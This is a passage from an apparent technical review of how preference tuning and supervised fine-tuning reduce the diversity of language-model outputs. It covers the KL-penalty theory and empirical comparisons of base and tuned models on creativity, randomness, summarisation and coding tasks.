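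When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. In one of the team's simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. Their log-probabilities under the reference model were about −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally probable in the optimum when

β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

As predicted, the simulation favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10. But different pairs of answers balance at different values of β, so no single setting can balance them all. The team also tested the popular idea that a KL penalty protects variety if it is averaged over the reference model's answers instead of the new model's. The optimum under that penalty has a different shape but is often just as concentrated.

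Setting β is harder still because an ordinary training run uses one value for every prompt, and the same value has very different effects on different prompts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for pass-or-fail rewards. For a model to pass 90% of the time, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. In the second case, a β of 0.23 would raise the pass rate to nearly 99%.

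The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. They count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a target that keeps the reference model's imbalance does not qualify. Dymetman describes the equal-reward case more favourably. As β approaches zero, the optimum for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the proportions among the right ones unchanged. Right answers are rare in that optimum only if they were already rare in the reference model. But a reward model that predicts human preferences seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so in RLHF the exponential effect of small reward gaps is the bigger concern. GX-Chen and colleagues propose to correct both problems by rescaling the rewards of good answers.

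### Why a score for one answer cannot reward variety

A standard reward model reads one prompt and one answer, with no record of what the language model said the last time someone asked. The average reward is

Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y)

summed over all possible answers y. Suppose one joke scores 1 and nine others score 0.99. A model that always tells the first joke earns 1 on average, and a model that tells all ten equally often earns 0.991. Mixing in another answer can never raise the average above the score of the best one. If all ten jokes score exactly 1, the two models earn the same, and the reward gives no reason to prefer the varied one. Dymetman makes this point about pass-or-fail rewards, where a model that repeats a single correct answer for ever gets the same score as one that uses them all.

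The raters may well like variety. Someone who asks five times for a cat's name would probably be annoyed to get Luna every time. But a rater who compares two answers to one prompt cannot record a preference for variety, because Luna is a good name each time. More raters, or more careful ones, would not change this as long as they judge answers one pair at a time.

The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on how the model spreads its probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty in a useful way:

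−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model, so the penalty includes a bonus for variety. The second term favours answers that were already probable under the reference model. Both terms have the weight β, so a developer who lowers β to get more reward also weakens the only bonus for variety. With an entropy bonus alone, reward gaps still have an exponential effect, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out.

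Rewards for single answers can still encourage variety within an answer. If a prompt asks for five names, the rater sees all five together and can mark the answer down for repeating Luna. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a remedy in which the user makes this kind of request, asking for several answers along with their probabilities.

### Does training reach the optimum?

All of these arguments concern the optimum, which can give everybody the same answer in practice while keeping every other answer possible. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, since exp(r/β) is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves this and infers that the tuned model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof is sound, but a probability can be above zero and still too small to matter. Answer B in the 60:40 example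 keeps a probability of about one in 3,300, and an answer with odds of one in e^100 will never appear in practice.

A more serious problem for the theory is that real training may not reach the optimum, as one of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Since the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. However, in all but one of the ordinary runs, over several values of β, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Ending on 1 could be close to the optimum if the base model favoured it very strongly, but ending on 2 could not, because with equal rewards the optimum never favours the rarer answer.

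Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model in training learns from the answers it produces, so a more frequent answer gets more updates. In their idealised version of training without a KL penalty, the ratio of two answers changes at the rate

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 40%, another correct answer 20%, and a wrong answer the remaining 40%. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The first gets a push of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The first answer pulls further ahead although the second is just as good, and as its lead grows, so does the difference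 in the pushes.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective. That overstates what will happen to tied answers in a training run of ordinary length. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1, every advantage shrinks towards zero, and the ratio changes more and more slowly, so how far a run collapses depends on its length and step size. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty opposes the collapse, but say that developers have to tune it carefully. A penalty with a very small β may be too weak to undo an early lead, which would fit the experiment with 1s and 2s. If a few lucky samples put the rarer number ahead early on, the same feedback can keep it ahead until the end.

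Dymetman adds that training can also miss the optimum because the model may be unable to represent it. In a toy example, a tiny model writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chooses each digit by looking only at the one before it, so it can't use the first digit when choosing the third. A simple way to pass is to repeat the same digit. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about half of its probability to the six passing sequences with a different middle digit. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the filtered model, but the closest by one measure passed only 39% of the time, and at a small β the reward outweighs everything else.

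Large language models can look back over the whole text, so they do not have this limitation. Dymetman argues that they have subtler ones, because memorising one good answer takes much less coordination than spreading probability correctly over all the good answers. Dymetman presents collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. When Dymetman let the toy model see both earlier digits, it could represent the filtered model, but it still collapsed at small β. In that case the path that training took must have caused the collapse, as Sinha and colleagues would expect.

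Each of these accounts implies that a stronger KL penalty should help preserve diversity. Kirk and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained with RLHF to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were less diverse than those of the SFT model it started from, so they varied the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1. But higher penalties made the summaries of any one post less diverse and generally worse.

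The researchers do not explain the result, and conclude only that adjusting the penalty did not let them trade performance for diversity. One possible cause is that the training software adds the penalty to the reward of each sampled answer, so with β = 1 random variation in the penalty may outweigh the reward model's score. Another is that settings such as the learning rate, which worked well at β = 0.05, worked poorly at larger values. Both are guesses, and the result comes from one model family and one task. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, tripling the penalty kept answers closer in length to the SFT model's, so a higher β can preserve some features of the reference model. Developers who raise β to recover variety still need to measure the variety, because the formula describes an optimum that their training run may never reach.

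## Base and tuned models compared on open-ended tasks

The simplest way to measure variety is to give a base model and its tuned version the same open-ended task many times. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Divergent Association Task, which psychologists use to measure people's creativity by asking for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. For example, "ocean, hammer, justice" would be a better start than "cat, dog, hamster".

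The score comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the company each word keeps in a large body of text. For a list of words, the score is

100 × average of (1 − cos(a, b))

over all pairs of words a and b. The cosine is close to 1 for two words that appear in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. People average 78.4.

Schapiro and colleagues collected 40 lists, or 400 words, from each of five base models and from their instruct versions, at a temperature of 1.

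| Model | Score, base | Score, instruct | Different words, base | Different words, instruct | Instruct version's most repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | basket (40 of 40 lists) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 | silence (35) |
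| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 | |

On average, tuning raised the score by four points and cut the number of different words by two-thirds. Someone who asks once will probably get a slightly better list from the instruct model, but someone who asks again will see many of the same words. Across 40 lists, the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B used 13 different words, only three more than if every list had been identical.

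The loss of variety is more certain than the improvement in scores, because all five instruct models used fewer different words, while Qwen's score fell and Gemma alone contributed more than half of the average gain. The comparison covers the whole second phase of training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Variety was measured by counting different words, so "sea" counts as new even if the previous list contained "ocean".

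A high score doesn't require much creativity either. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is furthest from those already on the list. It averaged 94.1. Among 55 tuned models, GPT-5.4 ranked first with "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth with "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. Among models with available data, scores on this test did not significantly predict how varied their answers to ordinary open-ended prompts were. Some tuned models combine a high score with a varied vocabulary. Command R+, from Cohere, ranked 14th and used 351 different words, as many as the most varied of the five base models.

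### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of human preferences in the summarising experiments where a stronger KL penalty failed to restore variety. They compared their Llama model after SFT with the same model after RLHF. The reward model used for RLHF was trained on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons.

For each of 500 Reddit posts, the team drew 16 summaries from each model at a temperature of 1 and measured their variety in three ways. The first measure counts distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second turns each summary into a vector that represents its meaning and takes one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. The third uses a separate model to detect whether sentences from two summaries contradict or imply each other, and counts more contradictions as more variety.

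After RLHF, the summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The third measure showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts, compared using one summary per post, also became more alike in wording and meaning, but only slightly. Similar experiments with five sizes of another model family, OPT, gave the same pattern.

The loss of variety among summaries of the same post may be partly an improvement, because 16 summaries of one post should agree about what happened. The loss of variety across different posts is smaller but harder to justify, since those summaries don't have the same reason to be alike. This second loss fits the common complaint that a chatbot writes about everything in the same voice.

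The raters' tastes alone don't explain that second loss. Kirk and colleagues also had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This applies the same tastes without reinforcement learning, and across posts the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT ones. The difference may come from how much each method can change a summary's probability. Picking the best of 16 can make a summary at most 16 times as likely, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

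Kirk and colleagues also ran the same measures on chat models trained to follow instructions, and found no meaningful differences between SFT and RLHF. They suspect the measures were unsuitable, because they work best on outputs of about a sentence, and these answers were much longer, especially after RLHF. A null result from an unsuitable measure doesn't show that variety survived, but it leaves the study's best-controlled evidence limited to summaries.

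The evidence for the other half of the trade-off, that RLHF improves quality, comes mainly from GPT-4's judgements. In a small check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the reference summaries 24% of the time and the SFT summaries 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. On 25 Reddit posts, human judges favoured RLHF over SFT by 48% to 40%. These samples are too small to show whether RLHF improves quality, but Stiennon and colleagues had already found, with far more data, that people clearly preferred summaries from models trained on human feedback.

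### Random numbers and guessing games

When a task calls for randomness, the right spread of answers is known in advance, so critics can't dismiss variety as error, as they can with summaries. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave such tasks to the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and to four tuned versions of each. The tuned versions were Meta's instruct model and three models from Tulu 3, an open training recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe.

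They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, with 7 slightly ahead. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's instruct model gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones. People also tend to pick 7. Since the base models already leaned towards 7, the result looks like the sharpening described earlier.

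When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, all the models came closer to using each number equally often, and the three Tulu versions of the 70-billion-parameter model came closer than the base model did. But they got there by avoiding repeats. Ten truly random draws from 11 numbers contain on average

11 × (1 − (10/11)^10) ≈ 6.8

different numbers, which means about three repeats. Only about one sequence in 650 has none. Three repeats was the most common result for the base models, while every tuned model most often produced none. A measure that looks only at how often each number appears would have ranked the tuned models as more random.

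Unpredictability also matters in games such as rock paper scissors, where an opponent who can guess the next move will win. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. In a second game, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to pick. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

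| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

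The base models did best in every column, though they were far from random. In rock paper scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, compared with 33% for a random player. The tuned models were more predictable, especially after a win or a tie, and the larger Llama Instruct sometimes put almost all the probability on one move.

The practical loss is small, because software can supply random numbers and no ordinary opponent can read a model's probabilities. The games are more useful as a diagnosis, because the user had asked for the variety that disappeared.

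### Original poems and pleasant ones

Poetry has no correct spread of answers, so West and Potts used human judges. Three 70-billion-parameter models (the base version of Llama 3.1, Llama Instruct and the full Tulu model) wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowdworkers compared random pairs from a set of 15 poems, five by each model. Depending on the comparison, they chose the poem they found more original, the one they found more pleasant, or the one they preferred.

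Poems by the base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. On overall preference, the base model won one contest, Llama Instruct one and Tulu two. One of the base model's coffee poems was about adenosine, receptors and synapses, while the tuned models wrote about aromas and mornings. Workers' preferences correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. If the raters whose choices train models have similar tastes, preference tuning will push poems towards pleasantness but not originality.

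The study is small. If all three models had the same chance in each contest, a given model would still win all four about one time in 81. The design also helped the base model by counting only the best poem in each contest, which favours a model whose poems vary widely. The typical base-model poem ranked below tenth out of 15 on preference. Ten of the 15 poems came from tuned models that seem to share a style, so a base-model poem may also have looked original partly because it was in the minority.

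### One mind or many

Two samples from a model can differ because of uncertainty alone. A person who is unsure what colour goes with "optimism" may say yellow today and orange tomorrow, and 150 copies of that person would give a wide range of answers without disagreeing. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate this uncertainty from real differences between people.

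They simulated 150 people by raising a model's temperature or by putting different text before the question, such as a description of a person. Each simulated person named a colour for each of 199 words, twice. For a given word, the team compared how far one person's two answers lay apart with how far different people's answers did:

d = |internal variation − variation across people| / √2

averaged over the simulated people. If all of them are copies of one uncertain mind, the two kinds of variation are about equal and d is close to zero. Real participants scored 15.8, because they agreed with themselves more than with each other.

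No model came close to the human score. Models with preference tuning generally scored the same as or lower than similar models without it, although the tuned Gemma model scored higher than its untuned counterpart when the team varied the temperature. In a second test, people and models judged which of two animals, or two American politicians, was more like a third. A clustering program used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of, say, a penguin. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probabilities by about 0.08, and few models reached the human level even without it.

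These results provide little evidence about base models or human raters. The study excluded its only base model, Llama 2, because it gave too many invalid answers. Llama 2 Chat, the only model trained on human preferences, therefore had no counterpart to compare it with. In the remaining pairs, the preferences came from AI judges. The two models in some of these pairs also differed in their earlier fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gap.

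Studies of one model at a time also miss similarity between models. A model could give ten different answers to a question while every other model gave the same ten. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this with 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models produce very similar answers. A user who asks a second chatbot for a new idea may therefore get much the same one.

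Individual models repeat themselves considerably. Schapiro and colleagues used Jiang and colleagues' published figures to estimate the average similarity between two answers by the same model to the same prompt. For 25 tuned models, the averages were between 0.77 and 0.89, where 1 means the two answers have the same vector. Some similarity is unavoidable because the answers share a topic, so these averages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people's answers would be. Models that did better on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, also tended to give less varied answers.

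Preference tuning is only one possible cause of similarity between models. Developers also train on much of the same web text, and often on answers written by other models. Jiang and colleagues did find one sign that preference tuning may contribute. They had 25 people rate each example, and reward models matched those ratings less well where individual tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A reward model that fits shared tastes better than personal ones would tend to push every developer's model towards the same widely liked answers.

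### Counting only the usable answers

The main objection to this evidence, except where tasks call for randomness, is that much of a base model's variety is worthless. An answer that breaks off into computer code scores high on most measures of variety because it differs so much from an answer to the question. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only usable answers.

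They began with programs, because a computer can check them without a human or AI judge. Each of 108 prompts described an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and left the model free to decide what to do with it. The models wrote 32 programs for each prompt. A program was usable if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results, however different the code looked. In its simplest form, the score is

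number of different usable programs / 32

On diversity measures that took into account whether the programs worked, the tuned models scored higher than the base models, and preference-tuned models scored higher on average than those with only SFT. Measures that ignored whether the programs worked gave the opposite ranking. Even among working programs, Shypula and colleagues found that the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did.

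Both findings can be true. Suppose an SFT model and a preference-tuned model each make 32 attempts at a program. The SFT model writes eight working programs, all different, and the preference-tuned model writes 24, half of which are repeats. The preference-tuned model's user still has 12 different programs to choose from instead of eight. A user with a fixed number of attempts benefits from the higher success rate, while one who can easily discard failures and keep sampling may do better with the more varied model.

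The score that the team used to compare pairs of programs has an odd feature. It counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same working program 16 times and fails 16 times would score

(16 × 16) / 496 ≈ 0.52

where 496 is the number of pairs among 32 programs. A model that writes the same program successfully all 32 times would score zero. If the share of working programs rises from 10% to 40%, the share of mixed pairs rises from about 18% to 48%, even if the model has no new ideas. Some of the apparent gain in variety may therefore only reflect a higher success rate.

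For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge both quality and similarity. They scored each pair of stories as

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

which has no problem with mixed pairs, since a worthless story brings the product to zero. The table shows the average results for the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 when the prompt contained no examples, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

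| Version | Quality | Difference between stories | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tulu, DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

The base model and the DPO model have almost the same combined score, but the base model wrote varied stories of middling quality, while the DPO model wrote good stories that resembled each other. Their scores are close because of how the formula weights quality and variety, and giving quality less weight would put the base model ahead. The quality scores also come from a tuned model, which may prefer the kind of writing that tuning encourages.

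Shypula and colleagues conclude from statistical tests across all their models that preference tuning also increases usable variety in stories, compared with both base models and SFT. Their raw scores only partly support this. The Tulu models usually scored higher than their base versions, but Llama 3.1 Instruct scored lower than its base version in all six comparisons (two model sizes, three kinds of prompt). Across 12 comparisons between a Tulu SFT model and its DPO version, the combined score averaged 16.9 for both, so DPO seems to have improved the stories' quality about as much as it reduced their variety.

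### Several answers in one

A tuned model can also include in a single answer the variety that a base model spreads across several. When asked whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark, a base model may say yes in one sample and no in the next, while a tuned model explains both positions every time. Repeated samples from the tuned model look alike, but a person who asks only once learns more from it than from the base model.

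Lake and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B. They sampled five answers to each of 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 requests for information or advice that had several good answers. They measured the similarity of two answers as the fraction of all their words that appear in both. For the disputed questions, average similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat. But the average length also rose, from 37 words to 412. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the tuned model's presented both.

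Longer answers may account for part of the rise in similarity, since two long texts will both contain most of the common words. But length can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the disputed questions averaged only 98 words and had a similarity of 0.45. Prompting can also narrow a model's answers. When Lake and colleagues gave the base model the URIAL prompt of sample answers, similarity rose to 0.23 on the disputed questions and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the other set. Some narrowing seems to come from getting a model to behave like an assistant, even without further training.

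Lake and colleagues then tested whether the tuned model's answers had lost useful content. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how fully a tuned answer covered its content. Base-model answers with content that the tuned answer lacked were mostly unhelpful, and helpful ones mostly repeated content already in the tuned answer. They conclude that much of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing poor answers and combining good ones.

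This reply works well for questions that ask for information, the kind the team chose, but less well for creative requests. Although one answer can list ten names for a cat, it can't be ten different poems, and an essay that gives both sides of a dispute doesn't replace two essays that each argue one side well. Five samples from a 7-billion-parameter base model are also unlikely to include its rarest good ideas, and this model was a poor assistant without the URIAL prompt. A more capable base model might have had more good ideas to lose in tuning.

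Lake and colleagues' result has different implications for a population than for an individual reader. A student who reads one balanced answer may be better informed than one who reads a single opinion. But if a thousand students ask the same question, they will all read much the same balanced answer, with the same omissions.

### When people write with a model

Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote with help from either GPT-3, a base model, or InstructGPT, which was tuned with RLHF. Shypula and colleagues report that the essays written with InstructGPT were less diverse, according to measures based on text vectors. The writers' own ideas evidently did not fully make up for the variety that tuning removes. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

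Texts become more alike even when writers ask a chatbot only to polish a finished draft, which leaves it much less to decide than an open-ended task does. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts by people, including Reddit stories and scientific papers from before ChatGPT. The meaning mostly survived, but the variation in how complex the writing was fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. The study had no base models for comparison, so the loss could come from preference tuning, other training, or the request to polish. A human editor given the same request might also make everyone's prose more alike.

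## Which stage of training narrows the answers

Measuring the variety of a model's answers after each stage of training can show how much of the loss is due to preference tuning. Without these measurements, people can easily blame the wrong stage, as an early episode shows.

### The case of text-davinci-002

In 2022, people using OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it answered some prompts almost the same way every time. When they asked "Are bugs real?", it kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while OpenAI's older base model davinci spread its answers fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense.

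These users blamed RLHF, and for months hardly anyone questioned the explanation. People later learned that OpenAI had trained this model without RLHF, using supervised fine-tuning on samples that raters had scored highly.

Raters had therefore still influenced the model, but through a weaker form of selection than RLHF. Suppose answers A and B are equally common, and raters give a high score to 60% of the A samples and 40% of the B samples. If the developer keeps only the high-scoring samples, a model that imitates them learns to give A and B in the ratio 60:40. RLHF with β = 0.05 would turn odds of 60:40 into about 3,300 to 1. Filtering makes one answer dominate only if raters reject nearly all the alternatives or if the samples were already narrow. The samples may well have been narrow here, because some may have come from RLHF models.

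Researchers later tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. On four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models.

This result doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of narrowing, because it covers only the token that contained the number. Some users found text-davinci-003 worse at poetry than its predecessor because it kept writing cheerful verse whatever they asked for. When Santurkar and colleagues gave it opinion-poll questions, it typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer. A model's stories can also always end the same way, even though each next word may be hard to predict. OpenAI researchers once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended at a wedding party.

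### Variety in tokens and in whole answers

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured how varied a model's next-token predictions and finished answers were after each training stage. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) provides figures for both. Liu sampled ten answers of up to 40 tokens to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. A program then put answers in the same group if their similarity was at least 0.4. Similarity here is the number of pairs of neighbouring characters that two answers share, divided by the number of different pairs they contain between them. The words "cat" and "cart", for example, share one pair (ca) out of four (ca, at, ar and rt), so their similarity is 0.25.

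| Models | Measure | Base | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | Groups per ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| | Questions with only one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| | Entropy per token (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 | Groups per ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| | Questions with only one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | Groups per ten answers | 9.26 | – | 3.58 |
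| | Questions with only one group | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |

Zephyr's training ended with DPO, and Tulu 3's ended with DPO followed by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A nat is a unit of entropy equal to about 1.44 bits.

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not, but the evidence is weak for whole answers. In the Zephyr series, the number of questions whose answers formed only one group rose from three after SFT to eight after DPO, out of 200. The average number of groups fell about as much during SFT (0.65) as during DPO (0.62). In the Tulu 3 series, the average fell during SFT and then rose again. The evidence is stronger for single tokens, since DPO accounts for 70% of Zephyr's loss of entropy per token.

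Grouping by character pairs also counts many rewordings as different answers. By this method, Mistral 7B Instruct's answers all fell into one group on only 1% of the 200 questions. When Liu used text vectors to group the answers by meaning, they all fell into one group on 78% of 50 questions. But raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.90 lowered this to 14%, so none of these percentages means much by itself. Comparisons between models are more reliable if the method stays the same.

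The large drop for Qwen3 14B depends partly on the 40-token limit. When Liu raised the limit to 200 tokens on 50 of the questions, the instruct model's average rose from 3.02 groups to 8.30. The shorter limit may have cut off its answers before they got past a shared opening. Liu is mainly concerned about software that estimates a model's uncertainty by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If a tuned model repeats one answer whether it is right or wrong, that check can't detect the errors. This concern applies especially to short answers.

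### Most of Olmo 3's loss came without raters

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in several versions, with a copy from every stage of training, which allows a much more detailed comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to stories. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The table gives the average change in variety at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

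| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when it imitated about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The measurements cover only its final answers, not its reasoning.

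The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. Its loss of 38 points combines a fall of 62 in the first round of SFT with a recovery of 24 in the second. Although SFT is usually the stage that reduces variety, Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader sources. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, likewise found that synthetic data from several sources can reduce the narrowing. The Olmo comparison is not a controlled test of this, because the two sets of examples also differ in content and format.

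The order of the stages affects how much narrowing each one appears to cause. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, probably because Think's answers already varied much less by then. If DPO had come first, it might have looked like the main cause in both models.

On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so measuring only wording would have suggested that tuning made the stories more diverse.

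Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following explicit instructions, so most of the narrowing there was real, but less than 10% remained on one programming test.

RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all its variety, which is easy for a model that has hardly changed. It also improved much less than Think. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. An AI judge rated its stories no better than the base model's, as one might expect, since its training didn't reward better stories.

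*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) also attributes the loss of diversity to SFT. As models trained on reasoning tasks became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, they became less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this.

No stage of Olmo 3's later training relied directly on human raters, yet Think and Instruct still lost about two-thirds of their variety.

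### Comparing preference-tuning methods

An earlier study by the same team did use people's choices directly. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and tested how well the training carried over to news articles.

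The study compared five methods. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. GRPO draws several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. DPO learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. KTO learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, and ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer while penalizing the rejected one. PPO and GRPO train on new answers that the model produces during training, while the other three use a fixed set.

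After SFT on human-written summaries, the average distance in meaning between summaries of the same text was 0.46. Preference tuning on the human comparisons gave lower averages, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO. This fits the loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues found with RLHF.

The team then replaced the human comparisons with pairs in which a larger model's summary of a news article always beat the original human one. The distance fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the methods that use a fixed set of answers. About 10% of the summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses" and then described what "the author" argued or advised. The template was about as common in the larger model's summaries, but appeared in only 0.2% of the human ones. The new pairs also covered different texts, so replacing people with a model doesn't fully explain the further drop.

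PPO and GRPO kept more variety on the same data, with distances of 0.22 and 0.25. GRPO did so without losing quality, as an AI judge preferred its news summaries to the human ones 80% of the time, compared with 79% for DPO's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that models trained with these methods copy the larger model's phrasing less because they learn from their own answers, while a KL penalty keeps them near the reference model. DPO and RLHF share a theoretical optimum, so the gap probably reflects how far each method moved the model towards it, and by what route. The team measured variety for only one model and one task.

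### The effect of chat markers

Tuned models normally receive each conversation in a template, with special markers that show where the user's and the model's turns begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. Across nine tasks, answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of story prompts, removing the template doubled the average distance between Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38.

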